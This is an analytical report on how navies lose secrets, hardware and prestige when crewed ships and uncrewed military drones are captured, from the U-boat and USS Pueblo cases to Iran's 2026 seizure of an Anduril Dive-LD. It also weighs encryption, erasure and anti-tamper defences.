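# Built-in defences against capture on uncrewed and autonomous military platforms

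## Boarding, capture and the defences a crew provides

An uncrewed platform is a vessel, vehicle or aircraft with no people aboard, steered by a remote operator or by its own software. Navies and armies use such platforms to survey the seabed, patrol coasts, clear mines and carry weapons. Some are autonomous, meaning they carry out their task for long periods without an operator's commands. Seizure means taking possession or control of a platform against its owner's will, and an uncrewed platform has no crew to resist it. The owner therefore has to decide in advance whether the platform should carry its own defences, which ones, and who may set them off.

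Navies have had enough crewed ships captured to know what harm a capture does and what sailors can and cannot do to prevent one.

### Why capture can cost more than loss

When a ship sinks in deep water, the secrets aboard are usually lost with it, but capture exposes any secrets the ship shares with the rest of the fleet. The damage grows until the owner learns of the capture. During the Second World War, each German submarine (U-boat) carried an Enigma machine for enciphering radio messages and the books needed to use it, so capturing one boat could expose the radio traffic of many others.

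On 9 May 1941 British escort ships forced U-110 to the surface in the North Atlantic, and its crew abandoned it. Balme (1941), who led the boarding party, wrote his report, *Boarding Primrose*, two days later. It describes a deserted control room with the lights on, books and gear strewn about, and a wireless office in perfect condition with the cipher machine still plugged in. His eight men had about five hours, and they formed a chain to pass the books up the hatch. Balme thought the Germans had destroyed nothing because they had set their demolition devices and expected the boat to sink at once; the prisoners had no idea that anyone had boarded it. He was not quite satisfied with this explanation, because somebody had taken the time to close both conning-tower hatches. U-110 sank before it reached port. The Imperial War Museums catalogue says it sank after the British took it in tow, while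 other accounts say the British sank it deliberately to keep the capture secret.

The captors of U-559 had far less time. On 30 October 1942 four British destroyers forced the U-boat to the surface off Egypt, and two sailors, Tony Fasson and Colin Grazier, climbed inside while it was filling with water. They found books in the captain's cabin and handed them to Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, then went back for equipment and drowned when the boat sank. According to National Museums Scotland's *The heroes of U-559*, the books were in water-soluble ink. This defence needs no order from anyone, but it failed because Brown kept the books dry. They reached the codebreakers at Bletchley Park on 24 November. According to Codes and Ciphers' *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, they were vital to breaking "Shark" again, a U-boat cipher the British had been unable to read for ten months.

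National Museums Scotland estimates that 1.25 million tons of shipping were saved in two months. Any such figure depends on a guess about what the U-boats would otherwise have sunk. The blackout was also not the only cause of the earlier losses, since the Germans were having success against British naval ciphers in the same period, according to an article in the Naval Historical Review. But even a fraction of that tonnage would be worth far more than the submarine the books came from.

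The best-documented capture of the Cold War is that of USS Pueblo, an American ship that intercepted radio signals, which North Korea seized in international waters on 23 January 1968. The crew hurriedly tried to destroy the documents and equipment aboard, but had little training for it. Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, concluded that perhaps 80 per cent of the documents and 95 per cent of the cipher equipment survived. The crew also threw equipment overboard, but the CIA reported in August 1968 that North Korean divers had recovered it, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025).

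North Korea also got information from the crew. Interrogators questioned some of the technicians as many as 20 times, and NSA judged that the answers saved North Korea three to six months of technical analysis. The Americans did not know exactly what they had lost. They presumed that Pueblo had offloaded its out-of-date cipher keys as directed, and debriefers did not learn until the crew came home eleven months later that keys for November and December 1967 had still been aboard (NSA, 1969).

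According to a declassified NSA account, the agency's standard view was that tactical cipher equipment would sometimes fall into enemy hands, so security had to rest on keys that changed every day. On that view, the loss of Pueblo's machines was regrettable but little more. That view depended on the keys being safe, but John Walker, a US Navy radioman, was passing keys to the Soviet Union. A few days after the seizure, a North Korean aircraft flew to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, which officials suspected came from the ship, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The Soviets thus had a chance to use the machines and keys together. The value of a captured item depends on what the captor already has, which the owner may not know.

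North Korea also kept Pueblo, which became the new centrepiece of a war museum in Pyongyang in 2013. Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) described it as the only commissioned US Navy ship still in foreign possession.

### Why a surfaced submarine is easy to take

A submarine's main protection is the water above it. Once damage or flat batteries force it to surface, it is slow and has few guns, and the crew must climb out through a narrow hatch to fire them, possibly under fire themselves. A submarine that has run aground is even more vulnerable because it cannot dive or turn away, and scuttling it (deliberately sinking it to prevent capture) achieves little in water shallow enough for divers to reach it.

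Captain Daniel Gallery of the US Navy based a plan on this weakness. In April 1944 his group of one small aircraft carrier and its escorts brought U-515 to the surface and fired on it at point-blank range. The submarine stayed afloat for 70 minutes. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Close Quarters Antisubmarine Warfare (Part 3)*, Gallery concluded that his men might have captured the boat if they had fired less at it, and he had every ship organise a boarding party before the next cruise.

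On 4 June 1944, depth charges jammed the rudder of the German submarine U-505 and flooded its after compartments. Its commander believed the boat was about to sink and ordered everyone off. The standard scuttling procedure used explosive charges, 14 of them according to Task & Purpose, and valves that let in the sea. Fries notes in *Defeating the Sharks* that the crew carried it out only in part. Nine Americans went down the hatch not knowing what resistance they might meet, according to the Griffin Museum of Science and Industry's *The hunt intensifies*. They closed the valves, disarmed the charges and gathered up the codebooks. The Navy towed the boat to Bermuda, which some American officers thought reckless because if the Germans had learned of the capture, they could have changed their ciphers and undone years of codebreaking.

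The crews of U-110 and U-505 had the means to scuttle their boats, but scuttling failed because it needed people to stay and finish the job. Both crews left believing that their boats would sink anyway. That belief was reasonable, and U-559 did sink with boarders inside.

Small arms mattered even less. Submarines carry them for sentries in harbour, for boarding other vessels and for the few men on deck to use if somebody comes alongside. Balme's party found a Tommy gun in an officer's clothes drawer and what he called an "anti-tank type of rifle", but nobody had fired at his boat as it approached. Once inside, his men put aside their revolvers, which they considered more of a danger than an asset.

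### What a crew does, and what goes with it

In these cases crews look rather ineffective at guarding secrets, but that is only one of the things a crew does when strangers approach.

| What a crew does | What remains with nobody aboard |
|---|---|
| Keeps watch and listens to the radio | Cameras and other sensors, and perhaps an operator looking at them |
| Warns people off by voice, light or signal | Recorded or relayed warnings |
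| Judges whether the people approaching are curious, in distress or hostile | An operator's judgement from a partial picture, or a rule in software |
| Resists | Only what the designers built in |
| Destroys secrets | Remote or automatic erasure, if something sets it off in time |
| Surrenders | Nothing |

People do these jobs unevenly. Mobley cites NSA's finding that qualified linguists aboard Pueblo would have understood 20 minutes before the first shots that North Korean boats were manoeuvring to fire, but the two linguists aboard lacked the skill. In some navies, resistance is a duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Search by foreign authorities* (2013) forbids an American commanding officer to let a foreign state's representatives search the ship while he has the capacity to repel them, and requires him to resist force "to the utmost of his or her power". The rule presupposes a person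 who can judge what "the utmost" means in the circumstances, such as the boats he faces and the weather.

A watchkeeper ashore can still exercise some of that judgement, but less reliably. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, describe software that lets one supervisor oversee several boats at once, so the supervisor may be attending to another boat when someone comes alongside. Savitz (2024), in *Uncrewed maritime vessels*, warns that a vessel's algorithms and its remote operators may both fail to detect an impending capture until it is too late.

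Surrender, the most easily overlooked item in the table, lets a crew signal that the attacker can stop shooting. The British ceased fire on U-110 when they saw the men on deck abandoning it. An uncrewed vessel has no lives to save by surrendering.

Removing the crew also makes a seizure less risky for the captor. Taking a crewed warship means a fight in which sailors may die, and their deaths can start a war. The Black Vault's *USS Pueblo Incident* puts the toll for Pueblo at one man killed and seven wounded. Taking an empty boat carries no such risk so long as nobody resists, so it is a safer way to test an opponent or steal from him. Martyn (2025), in *Robotic Kraken*, argues more broadly that uncrewed vessels may lower the threshold for using force.

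Removing the crew also deprives the captor of hostages. The United States held back from retaliating over Pueblo mainly to get its crew home, and it obtained their release with a written apology that it publicly repudiated. With no prisoners to protect, an owner could respond to a seizure more freely, even by sinking its own vessel, though it's not clear that owners would. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 31 people aboard, and Washington did not retaliate even though there were no prisoners to recover. Mobley lists a lack of ready plans and forces among the problems in both crises. If a government will not retaliate for 31 deaths, a captor may reasonably doubt that it will do so for a missing machine. On balance, then, removing the crew makes seizure less risky for the captor.

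### Four ways to take an uncrewed platform

*Boarding* means that people climb onto or enter the platform. An anti-boarding measure is any built-in feature meant to prevent, deter or defeat them. Boarding is the slowest way to capture a whole platform but the best way to take particular items quickly, as on U-559.

*Towing* captures the whole platform, but it is harder than it sounds. When Balme tried to tow U-110, the first wire broke as soon as it came under strain. The second chafed on the submarine's bow until he let it go, and he managed a lasting tow only with extra hands and a proper shackle. Throughout, one of the submarine's motors kept running slow ahead, and the engineers who came to help could not work out how to stop it. A small, light boat would pose fewer of these difficulties.

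*Lifting out* works on platforms small enough to haul aboard another vessel by hand or crane. It can take only minutes and requires no knowledge of how the platform works. The crew of a Chinese boat took an American underwater glider this way in 2016.

*Taking over the controls* requires no physical contact. It means making the platform obey someone other than an authorised controller, a person whom the owner has entitled to command it or switch it off. Attackers usually target the radio link and the navigation signals. Jamming drowns those signals out, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Jamming alone does not give the captor control, but it may leave a remotely steered boat adrift and its operator unable to monitor it, which makes the boat much easier to tow away. Savitz adds that constant transmission makes a surface vessel easier to track and capture. Radio hardly penetrates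 water, so a submerged vessel without a cable gives an outsider almost no link to attack, but its owner may also receive no signal when it disappears.

### Three families of defence

Some defences *deny value* by leaving a captor little worth having on the platform. The simplest is to put fewer secrets aboard. Anti-tamper features prevent or delay the extraction of sensitive technology or data from captured equipment. Self-destruct, a built-in means of destroying a platform or its contents on command or automatically, also denies value, as does scuttling. An owner may also build a platform to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that losing it, even to a captor, is acceptable.

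Other defences *warn and obstruct* by warning people to keep away, alerting the owner, or making the platform hard to climb, open, tow or steer. They delay capture, which helps only if somebody or something uses the extra time.

The remaining defences use force against the people attempting the seizure or against their boats. They range from machine guns to measures that only cause discomfort.

Stewart's *USS Pueblo Captured* lists several American remedies after the ship's capture: limiting classified technical material to what the mission absolutely required, arming similar ships more heavily, and providing armed escorts for sensitive operations. By late 1969 the secretary of defense had gone further and told the Navy to get rid of its shipboard intelligence platforms. Not sending the vessel is also an option for uncrewed platforms.

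The families overlap because a defence meant to deny value can also kill people. A scuttling charge, for example, could have killed the nine men inside U-505. Whether a defence counts as force therefore depends partly on who is likely to be aboard when it operates.

### Three example platforms

A defence that suits one platform may be absurd on another, so it helps to keep three concrete ones in view.

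*Platform A* is an unarmed survey submersible that spends weeks measuring the water, mostly out of contact. A few people in a small boat could lift it out. The US Navy operates similar craft. Sparrow and Lucas describe a Navy glider that moves by changing its buoyancy and can travel for up to a month at a time, and Martyn reports that the Navy's oceanographic office has more than 130 craft for such work.

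*Platform B* is a patrol boat with a remotely operated gun. It works near coasts and harbours, where fishermen, smugglers and foreign patrols may come close. An operator elsewhere watches through its cameras and decides whether to fire. The US Navy tested a similar boat as early as 2002, called Spartan Scout, which was a version of an inflatable boat armed with .50-calibre machine guns.

*Platform C* is a large missile-carrying surface vessel that can sail for long periods without commands. It is the most speculative of the three; the nearest project Martyn mentions is the US Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessel. Nobody could lift it out of the water, and towing it would take a substantial ship. But a boarding party that took control of it would have live missiles as well as secrets.

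## What is lost when an uncrewed platform is captured

Since 2011, Iran, China and the Houthi movement in Yemen have all taken American uncrewed platforms. These cases are good evidence of how captures happen, because one side usually releases pictures and the other has to respond. They are weaker evidence of what the captor learned, because the captor has reason to exaggerate this and the owner has reason to play it down.

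The owner of a captured platform can lose the hardware, the data stored aboard, secrecy about how the platform works, public standing when the captor displays it, and control of any weapons it carries.

### Captures from 2011 to 2022

In December 2011, Iranian television showed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance aircraft. Iranian officials claimed that their electronic warfare specialists had taken over its controls and landed it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published evidence that settles the matter. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that American officials had considered a covert mission to recover or destroy the aircraft but decided against it for fear of a wider clash. President Barack Obama publicly asked for its return, according to Military Times' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater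 drone* (2026), but Iran kept it.

The glider that China took in December 2016 was a much smaller loss. USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, was about to retrieve it some 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a small boat from a Chinese naval vessel took it. The Americans demanded the glider back by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed off with it. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified object to protect passing ships. Five days later, after American protests, China handed the glider to a US destroyer. The Pentagon valued the glider at about $150,000 and said its measurements of the water were unclassified.

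Much less is public about the submersible the Houthis displayed in a video in January 2018. It looked like a REMUS 600, a torpedo-shaped craft that the US Navy uses for surveys and mine-hunting. The Houthis claimed their divers had captured it, but it may already have been broken when they found it. There is no public sign that it ever came back.

Late on 29 August 2022, a ship from the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) tied a line to a US Saildrone in the central Gulf and began towing it away. Saildrones are wind-powered surface craft that carry cameras, radar and other sensors. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Navy Says Iran Seized, Later Let Go of American Sea Drone*, a US patrol boat and a helicopter followed the Iranian ship, and the Americans told its crew by radio whose craft they were towing. After about four hours the Iranians unhooked the line and left.

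Days later an Iranian warship took two more Saildrones in the Red Sea. Its crew pulled them out of the water and returned them the next day under American pressure, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That article identifies the ship as the Iranian Navy's frigate Jamaran, but *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, from the defence news site TWZ (formerly The War Zone), attributes the seizure to the IRGC.

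The method of seizure affected how easily the owner could respond. While a craft is being towed, its owner can follow it and wait. Once it is on the deck of a foreign warship, the owner can recover it by force only by boarding or attacking that ship. The United States recovered the glider and all three Saildrones without a fight, and in each case it had seen the seizure and knew whom to press for the craft's return. It did not recover the RQ-170, which had come down inside Iran.

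### The Dive-LD, September 2026

The next capture came during a war. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to vessels linked to the United States or Israel on 28 February 2026, after the two countries struck its territory, according to Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says captured 2nd U.S. unmanned submersible in Hormuz Strait* (2026). The US Navy used robot boats and submersibles to help clear mines from the area. It also had at least one Dive-LD working there, an autonomous submersible built by the American company Anduril. The Dive-LD is 5.8 metres long, weighs about three tons and can operate for about ten days at a time.

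On 8 September the IRGC announced that its navy had captured a Dive-LD at the entrance to the strait at dawn, in what it called a complex intelligence and operational action. Naval News' *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* matched the flood holes, fastenings and small transparent mast in the IRGC's pictures to the American design, and Anduril later confirmed the loss to TWZ. The footage shows a crane lifting a submersible out of the water, which is not evidence of a complex operation.

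Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the craft had malfunctioned while surveying regional waters and was "essentially dead in the water for more than a day", according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Iranian forces may have spotted a drifting craft, picked it up and described the recovery as an operation. Reuters could not verify Iran's claims, and the Pentagon's statement did not address them (Ali, Brock and Jeans, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*).

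On 6 September the IRGC had announced that it had attacked an American uncrewed submarine trying to enter the strait. Binnie notes in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* that the IRGC did not link that announcement to the capture. A malfunction "more than a day" before 8 September could have happened at about the time of the claimed attack, so the attack might have caused it. But no one has offered evidence for this, and the IRGC would have had strong reason to claim the connection if it could.

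#### Was anything sensitive aboard?

Hawkins also called the craft an older model and said that it had not gathered sensitive data and had no classified sonar or radar aboard. Hawkins did not mention navigation software, communications equipment or cipher keys in that description. "Older" is relative, because Anduril announced its first delivery to the Navy only in April 2025.

An Anduril spokesperson told TWZ that the Dive-LD was attritable and had already worked for thousands of hours in the region. The company's founder, Palmer Luckey, wrote that the craft was designed for places where "capture is an expected possibility", as Binnie reports. This is a reasonable answer about the cost of the hardware, but what Iran could learn from the craft might still harm its owner.

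#### Did the Americans know where it was?

TWZ inferred that US forces had completely lost track of the craft, reasoning that they would otherwise have destroyed it before or during the Iranian recovery. Central Command's account makes the loss more awkward, because it implies that the Navy had more than a day to find a disabled craft.

The inference is plausible but uncertain, because American commanders may have known roughly where the craft was and decided that a $2.5 million machine did not justify sending a helicopter or ship so close to Iranian forces. TWZ acknowledges that outsiders do not know what attempts they made to recover it.

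An incident about a week later favours TWZ's reading. According to Soha's *Iran tuyên bố bắt sống thiết bị lặn không người lái*, a Vietnamese report, the US military said in mid-September that it had stopped the IRGC from seizing a Saildrone by attacking two Iranian boats. The United States was therefore willing in wartime to use force against boats to keep an uncrewed platform, whereas in 2022 it had only shadowed the captor and radioed it. But a Saildrone stays on the surface, where its owner can keep in contact with it, so the Navy had a much better chance of noticing the attempted seizure in time.

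#### Did it erase or destroy anything?

No official statement in the coverage of the capture mentions a self-destruct or an erasure function. The most specific claims come from an Arabic-language article by the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS, *اختراق استخباراتي إيراني.. كيف استولى الإيرانيون على روبوت تجسس أمريكي؟*. It reports that the craft had no explosive charge, because US Navy safety rules forbid one in uncrewed vehicles that travel aboard crewed ships, and because a drifting explosive would endanger civilian shipping. It also reports that the Pentagon said the cipher keys and software were erased automatically as soon as the connection was cut.

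The article names no official or document as the source for either claim. The part about erasure is also hard to take literally, because a submersible loses its radio connection every time it dives and could not do its job if it wiped its software each time. Something else, such as a long silence or someone opening the hull, might have set off an erasure, but this is a guess.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Military Times that the software has built-in defences, but he did not say that they had worked. It is therefore unclear whether the Dive-LD protected its contents.

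#### A second submersible?

On 27 September the IRGC claimed to have captured another craft in the strait, a REMUS 600, and to have passed it to specialists for data recovery. It later called the craft a Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish, according to Gulf News' *IRGC repeats US drone seizure claim in Strait of Hormuz*. Both names could describe the same craft, because the Kingfish is the US Navy's version of the REMUS 600.

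This time the US military denied losing any such craft, according to a Greek report, Newsbomb's *Στενά του Ορμούζ*, which adds that nobody had independently confirmed the claimed capture. The IRGC released video of a craft coming out of the water, but video alone does not establish when or where that happened or who owned the craft, so the capture remains unconfirmed.

### Hardware

The loss of hardware is the best documented of the five losses and usually the least important. Iran indisputably has a Dive-LD, and DefenseScoop reported a price of around $2.5 million in 2024. According to Sandboxx (2026), an American military news site, that is about the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Anduril builds around 50 of the craft a year, or about one a week.

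The price of a captured platform does not include the work its owner cannot do while it is missing. This loss hardly matters to a navy with dozens of similar craft, but a navy with three would have to give up a third of its surveys.

### Data

Little is publicly known about what captors have read from these platforms. The closest thing to public evidence is aerial footage that Iranian state television broadcast in February 2013, which the IRGC said it had decoded from the captured RQ-170. If the footage was genuine, at least some recordings survived the capture and Iran was eventually able to read them. That took more than a year, by which time the recordings had probably lost much of their military value.

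There are only assertions about what was lost with the Dive-LD. *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, suggests that the capture could expose navigation data and seabed intelligence, but Iran has not published any such data. The craft works for about ten days at a time and has served for thousands of hours, so it must have returned to its operators repeatedly, and they presumably copied its measurements each time. If they also cleared its memory, Iran got at most one trip's worth of measurements.

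Data from even one trip could be useful to Iran. TWZ reports that accurate seabed maps would be valuable along a shipping route close to the coast of Oman, where US forces have been helping vessels in and out of the Gulf. The craft's track would also show which waters the Americans had thought worth surveying, so the pattern of depth measurements can reveal something even when the owner is right that each one is unclassified.

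Losing cipher keys would be worse, because other platforms may use the same keys, which is also why the U-boat captures were so damaging. A captor that wants a public triumph gives up some of the intelligence value by alerting the owner. The British kept quiet about U-110, but the IRGC announced its capture of the Dive-LD the same day, so the Americans could change any key or procedure it shared with other craft.

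The known cases may also be a misleading sample, because one side chose to publicise them. A captor that secretly picked up a submersible and copied its memory would do more harm, and the owner might record the craft as lost at sea.

### Design knowledge and reverse engineering

Reverse-engineering a platform means working out from a finished example how it works and how to build it. Governments and newspapers use the term loosely, for anything from taking a machine apart to manufacturing an equivalent, and the evidence for these activities is very different.

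Iran's strongest case for having copied a captured drone is the American RQ-170. In 2014, more than two years after the capture, Iran exhibited what it called a copy. The newspaper Kayhan's *آغاز تجربه170 RQ این بار از دل آبها* repeats the official claim that Iran developed two drones, the Simorgh and the Saegheh, by reverse engineering the RQ-170. Some outside support for this came in February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace and Israeli officials described it as modelled on the RQ-170. Iran therefore produced aircraft of a similar shape that could fly missions, not just a mock-up for an exhibition.

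That is far from proof that Iran reproduced the RQ-170. Engineers can copy an aircraft's outline by measuring it, and to some extent from photographs. A matching outline is little evidence that the copy has comparable coatings, sensors, engine or flight software, which largely determine how hard the aircraft is to detect and what it can observe. No one can tell how far Iran's drone industry would have got without the capture. The fair conclusion is that Iran copied the general design and probably learned more than that, but how much more is not public.

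Iran has so far only announced an intention to reverse-engineer the Dive-LD. Its embassy in Hyderabad joked on X about an "unboxing ceremony" by reverse engineers the next morning. About two weeks after the capture, an IRGC spokesman said reverse engineering would begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). If the RQ-170 is a guide, an Iranian lookalike might take two or three years to appear, and its existence alone would not show how well it worked.

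Clark thinks Iranian engineers could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems, but expects the software to be harder. Sandboxx doubts there is much highly classified know-how to find, because Anduril used as many off-the-shelf components as it could and 3D-printed the rest. It says Iran might learn something about Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software, though most of Lattice runs elsewhere.

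Off-the-shelf parts contain few secrets, but a captor can also hope to buy the same parts or close substitutes, whereas it could not buy the coating of a stealth aircraft. The most useful discovery might be how Anduril combined ordinary parts into the Dive-LD, a craft that can work alone for ten days. The Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club argues much the same in *شکار زیرسطحیهای آمریکایی، غنیمتی فناورانه برای مهندسان ایرانی + فیلم*, saying that the main value of such a craft may lie in comparing its hull, propulsion, navigation and energy supply with Iran's own designs, rather than in copying it exactly. This claim is more modest and more believable than the official boasts. Naval News considers the Dive-LD significantly more sophisticated than Iranian submersibles, but Iran already builds several types and has supplied at least two to the Houthis, so its engineers have their own designs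 to improve.

Capture may also harm the owners of related craft. The Dive-LD served as a testbed for Ghost Shark, a larger submersible that Anduril developed for Australia, and Iran can now inspect whatever the two designs have in common. TWZ and Naval News both raise the possibility that Iran will share the craft with Russia or China, but neither reports that it has done so. Press TV has published close-up footage of the sensors, body panels and fasteners, so any navy can study those parts of the exterior.

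A captor can also study a platform to learn how to defeat it. Submersibles like the Dive-LD depend on staying hidden and, as Sandboxx notes, are too slow to escape once found. Iran could put the captured Dive-LD back in the water and measure how much noise it makes and how it appears on sonar. These tests might help Iran find the next one, and they would be quicker than building a copy. They would also leave no visible product, so the absence of an Iranian copy in 2028 would not show that the capture had been harmless.

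### Propaganda value

The propaganda gain is well documented because captors publicise it. Iranian embassies around the world mocked the United States over the capture of the Dive-LD, and the one in Ghana wrote that Iranian forces had picked it up "like a plastic bottle in a fishing net". According to Press TV's *IRGC says US unmanned submersible capture demonstrates Hormuz surveillance strength* (2026), the IRGC presented the capture as proof that it could watch the Strait of Hormuz effectively.

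Mona Yacoubian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Military Times that Iran was adept at using such events to portray the United States as inept and itself as able to keep control of the strait. However, no one seems to have measured how much these portrayals have influenced other governments or shipping companies.

The owner cannot explain the capture without embarrassment. Central Command denied that Iran had achieved a military success, explaining that the craft had broken down. Military Times noted that this explanation conflicted with Anduril's advertising, which calls the Dive-LD "the most reliable and flexible" large submersible of its kind.

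A captured platform's propaganda value depends very little on what is inside it. Audiences respond to the sight of an intact, recognisable American machine in Iranian hands, so a platform that had erased every secret could still embarrass its owner. The captor may not even need a real capture. The IRGC called its second submersible a technological and intelligence trophy and got international coverage for it despite the American denial.

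### Weapons in the captor's hands

None of these captures is known to have given the captor a weapon. Naval News says that a Dive-LD could conceivably be armed, but nothing suggests that this one was. Almost all the evidence on the loss of weapons, which could do the most direct harm, is therefore indirect.

Armed uncrewed boats are now in use, and some have washed ashore in Turkey. TWZ reports that US forces sent boats loaded with explosives against Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base in July 2026. If such a boat fails before reaching its target, whoever finds it has a live weapon and may not realise it is armed.

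A captor could fire a captured weapon, take it apart to study it, or display it. Firing it may be difficult if the weapon needs codes or commands that the captor lacks, but studying it requires only time and a safe place to work. Even if the captor never launches a captured missile, it can add to the design knowledge they gain, and this affects every ship and aircraft that carries the same missile.

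### How the losses compare on platforms A, B and C

The ratings below are judgements that assume the captor is a state with competent engineers and the platform has no special protection. The cases above resemble platform A closely and platform B only slightly, and nobody is publicly known to have captured anything like platform C.

| Loss | A: unarmed survey submersible | B: patrol boat with a remotely operated gun | C: large missile-carrying vessel |
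|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Low | Low to moderate | High |
| Data | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |
| Design knowledge | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |
| Propaganda value | Moderate | Moderate to high | Very high |
| Weapons | None | Moderate | Very high |

For A, the range on data reflects how recently the operators cleared the craft's memory and whether it holds keys that other craft use. The 2016 glider belongs at the bottom of the range for design knowledge, since anyone could buy something similar. The Dive-LD belongs nearer the top because of its autonomy and link to a newer design.

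B carries a different sort of data. Its cameras have recorded how the owner patrols a harbour, and a captor may be able to learn from its software how close a stranger can come before the operator reacts. A smuggler might value this information more than a foreign navy would. The gun would add little to a state's arsenal but could matter a good deal to a criminal gang. The worst case is a captor taking over the controls while the gun still works, because they could then fire on people from a boat that everyone believes its owner still controls.

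C rates high throughout, partly because an owner would have only a few. It would need to exchange information with other warships to find targets, so its data and keys could expose the fleet. As a trophy, it would resemble USS Pueblo more than the Dive-LD. A vessel of that size would be very hard to hide, so the owner would probably know within hours that it was missing and could begin changing keys. The missiles would remain a problem because the owner cannot change their design the way it can change a key.

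## Defences that leave a captor with nothing useful

The simplest way to keep information from a captor is not to carry it. An uncrewed platform can send its recordings to its owner as it makes them, then delete its own copies. A surface craft with a satellite link can do this continuously, but a submersible can do it only when it surfaces, so platform A always carries whatever it has measured since its last transmission.

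Some information has to stay aboard. Even a craft that records nothing needs its route, a way to find its owner again and keys for its radio messages. Platform B also needs the software that alerts its operator to approaching boats.

### Encryption and erasure

The platform encrypts the data it keeps aboard, so nobody can read them without the key, a short string of digits. In an emergency it needs to destroy only the key, which takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a large disk can take hours.

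The weak point of encryption is the key, which has to be in the platform's memory while the platform is using its data. A captor who keeps the platform running may be able to extract it. Public-key encryption avoids this problem for recordings, because it uses one key to encrypt data and a different one to decrypt them. If the decryption key stays ashore, neither the platform nor a captor can read the stored recordings. This protection requires no action at the moment of capture, which suits a survey craft well. But it cannot protect maps, software and radio keys, because the platform must be able to read those itself.

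To protect these, the platform has to erase something when triggered by an order, a sensor or a rule in its software. The erasure may start too late, or when nobody has touched the craft. By early 2017, two months after China took the glider, the US Navy was studying how a captured vehicle could "get wiped", according to Captain Jonathan Rucker, who managed its uncrewed maritime systems and was quoted in Defense Daily's *Navy Aims To Protect Sensitive Information On Captured Unmanned Sea Systems*. Many crewed systems already had such procedures. The outcome of the study is not public.

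An owner can also limit the usefulness of a stolen key by giving every craft its own keys and replacing them often. *The U.S. Navy’s Cybersecurity Program Office (PMW 130) Leads the Charge* (Leister, 2024) describes Navy support for "zero trust" in uncrewed systems, an approach in which a network checks every device and request instead of trusting whatever is already connected. A captured boat would then give its captor much less access to other systems, but its own credentials would still work until the owner noticed the loss and cancelled them.

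### What anti-tamper policy requires

Erasing data does not protect secrets built into the hardware, such as the design of a chip or sensor. Anti-tamper features make such a component hard to open, read or copy, and some make it unusable if anyone tries.

The Department of Defense's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), governs American anti-tamper work. It defines anti-tamper as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of what it calls critical program information. Delay matters because a state with good laboratories and several years may get through most protections, but by then the technology may be out of date.

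In the briefing *Critical Program Information Identification*, Woods (2022), the Pentagon's director of anti-tamper, defines critical program information narrowly, as elements of a capability that contribute to the American forces' technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine the country's military pre-eminence. These elements can be algorithms or hardware, on the system itself or on its training and maintenance equipment. The briefing leaves the protection of data on a system to classification and cybersecurity rules. A captor could therefore recover seabed measurements from a submersible that met every anti-tamper requirement.

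Under the directive, each military service must decide how much protection a system needs by weighing the consequences of a compromise against how exposed the system will be. The service then plans, builds in and tests the protection, and evaluators independent of the programme check the result. The director of the NSA confirms that the encryption is as strong as the anti-tamper protection requires. The secretary of the Air Force runs the effort for the whole department and confirms that a protected system meets the requirements before export.

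The directive calls for cost-effective protection, with anti-tamper "when warranted". It does not mention uncrewed platforms or require erasure or self-destruct on any system. Exposure should still weigh heavily for a craft that spends ten days alone off a hostile coast. Woods lists a change in where a system operates among the reasons to reassess its protection, and tells programmes to look for critical items inherited from other programmes. So if the Navy moved a protected sensor from a destroyer to platform C, it ought to review the protection again, even though the sensor had not changed.

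Anti-tamper can fail because the owner protects the wrong things. Woods reports a complaint from the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents arms manufacturers, that the identification of critical items "is often not accurate, consistent, or repeatable". The association adds that unnecessary anti-tamper takes money from new equipment. Its members are not neutral, since they would like fewer requirements, but the Pentagon partly supported the complaint by acknowledging several conflicting definitions and setting up working groups.

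Woods also said in 2022 that the Pentagon was updating the directive to clarify who is responsible for protecting equipment against hands-on reverse engineering when it may be outside American control. A captured drone fits that description. A follow-up briefing, Woods (2023), still offered only a "preliminary definition" of critical program information. In August 2026 *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the 2015 text, last changed in December 2020 only to move responsibility from one office to another.

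### The Navy's statements on uncrewed vessels

The usual evidence for how the Navy intends to protect its uncrewed vessels is two Navy statements, both more limited than they sound in summaries.

Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who then ran the Navy's programmes for uncrewed and small combatants, discussed tampering in a 2020 webinar that *National Defense* magazine reported. It was probably the 23 June event announced in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* (2020). According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the magazine's report, the Navy was testing anti-tamper technologies in prototype vessels and had considered tampering in wargames. Potomac Officers Club's *Navy to Strengthen Cybersecurity on Unmanned Vessels* quotes him as saying that tampering was "a little bit of a different problem" for uncrewed vessels, since sailors are not always aboard to deal with it. Both summaries are mainly about hackers.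 They are evidence that the Navy was working on the problem, but not that it had chosen a defence against people who climb aboard.

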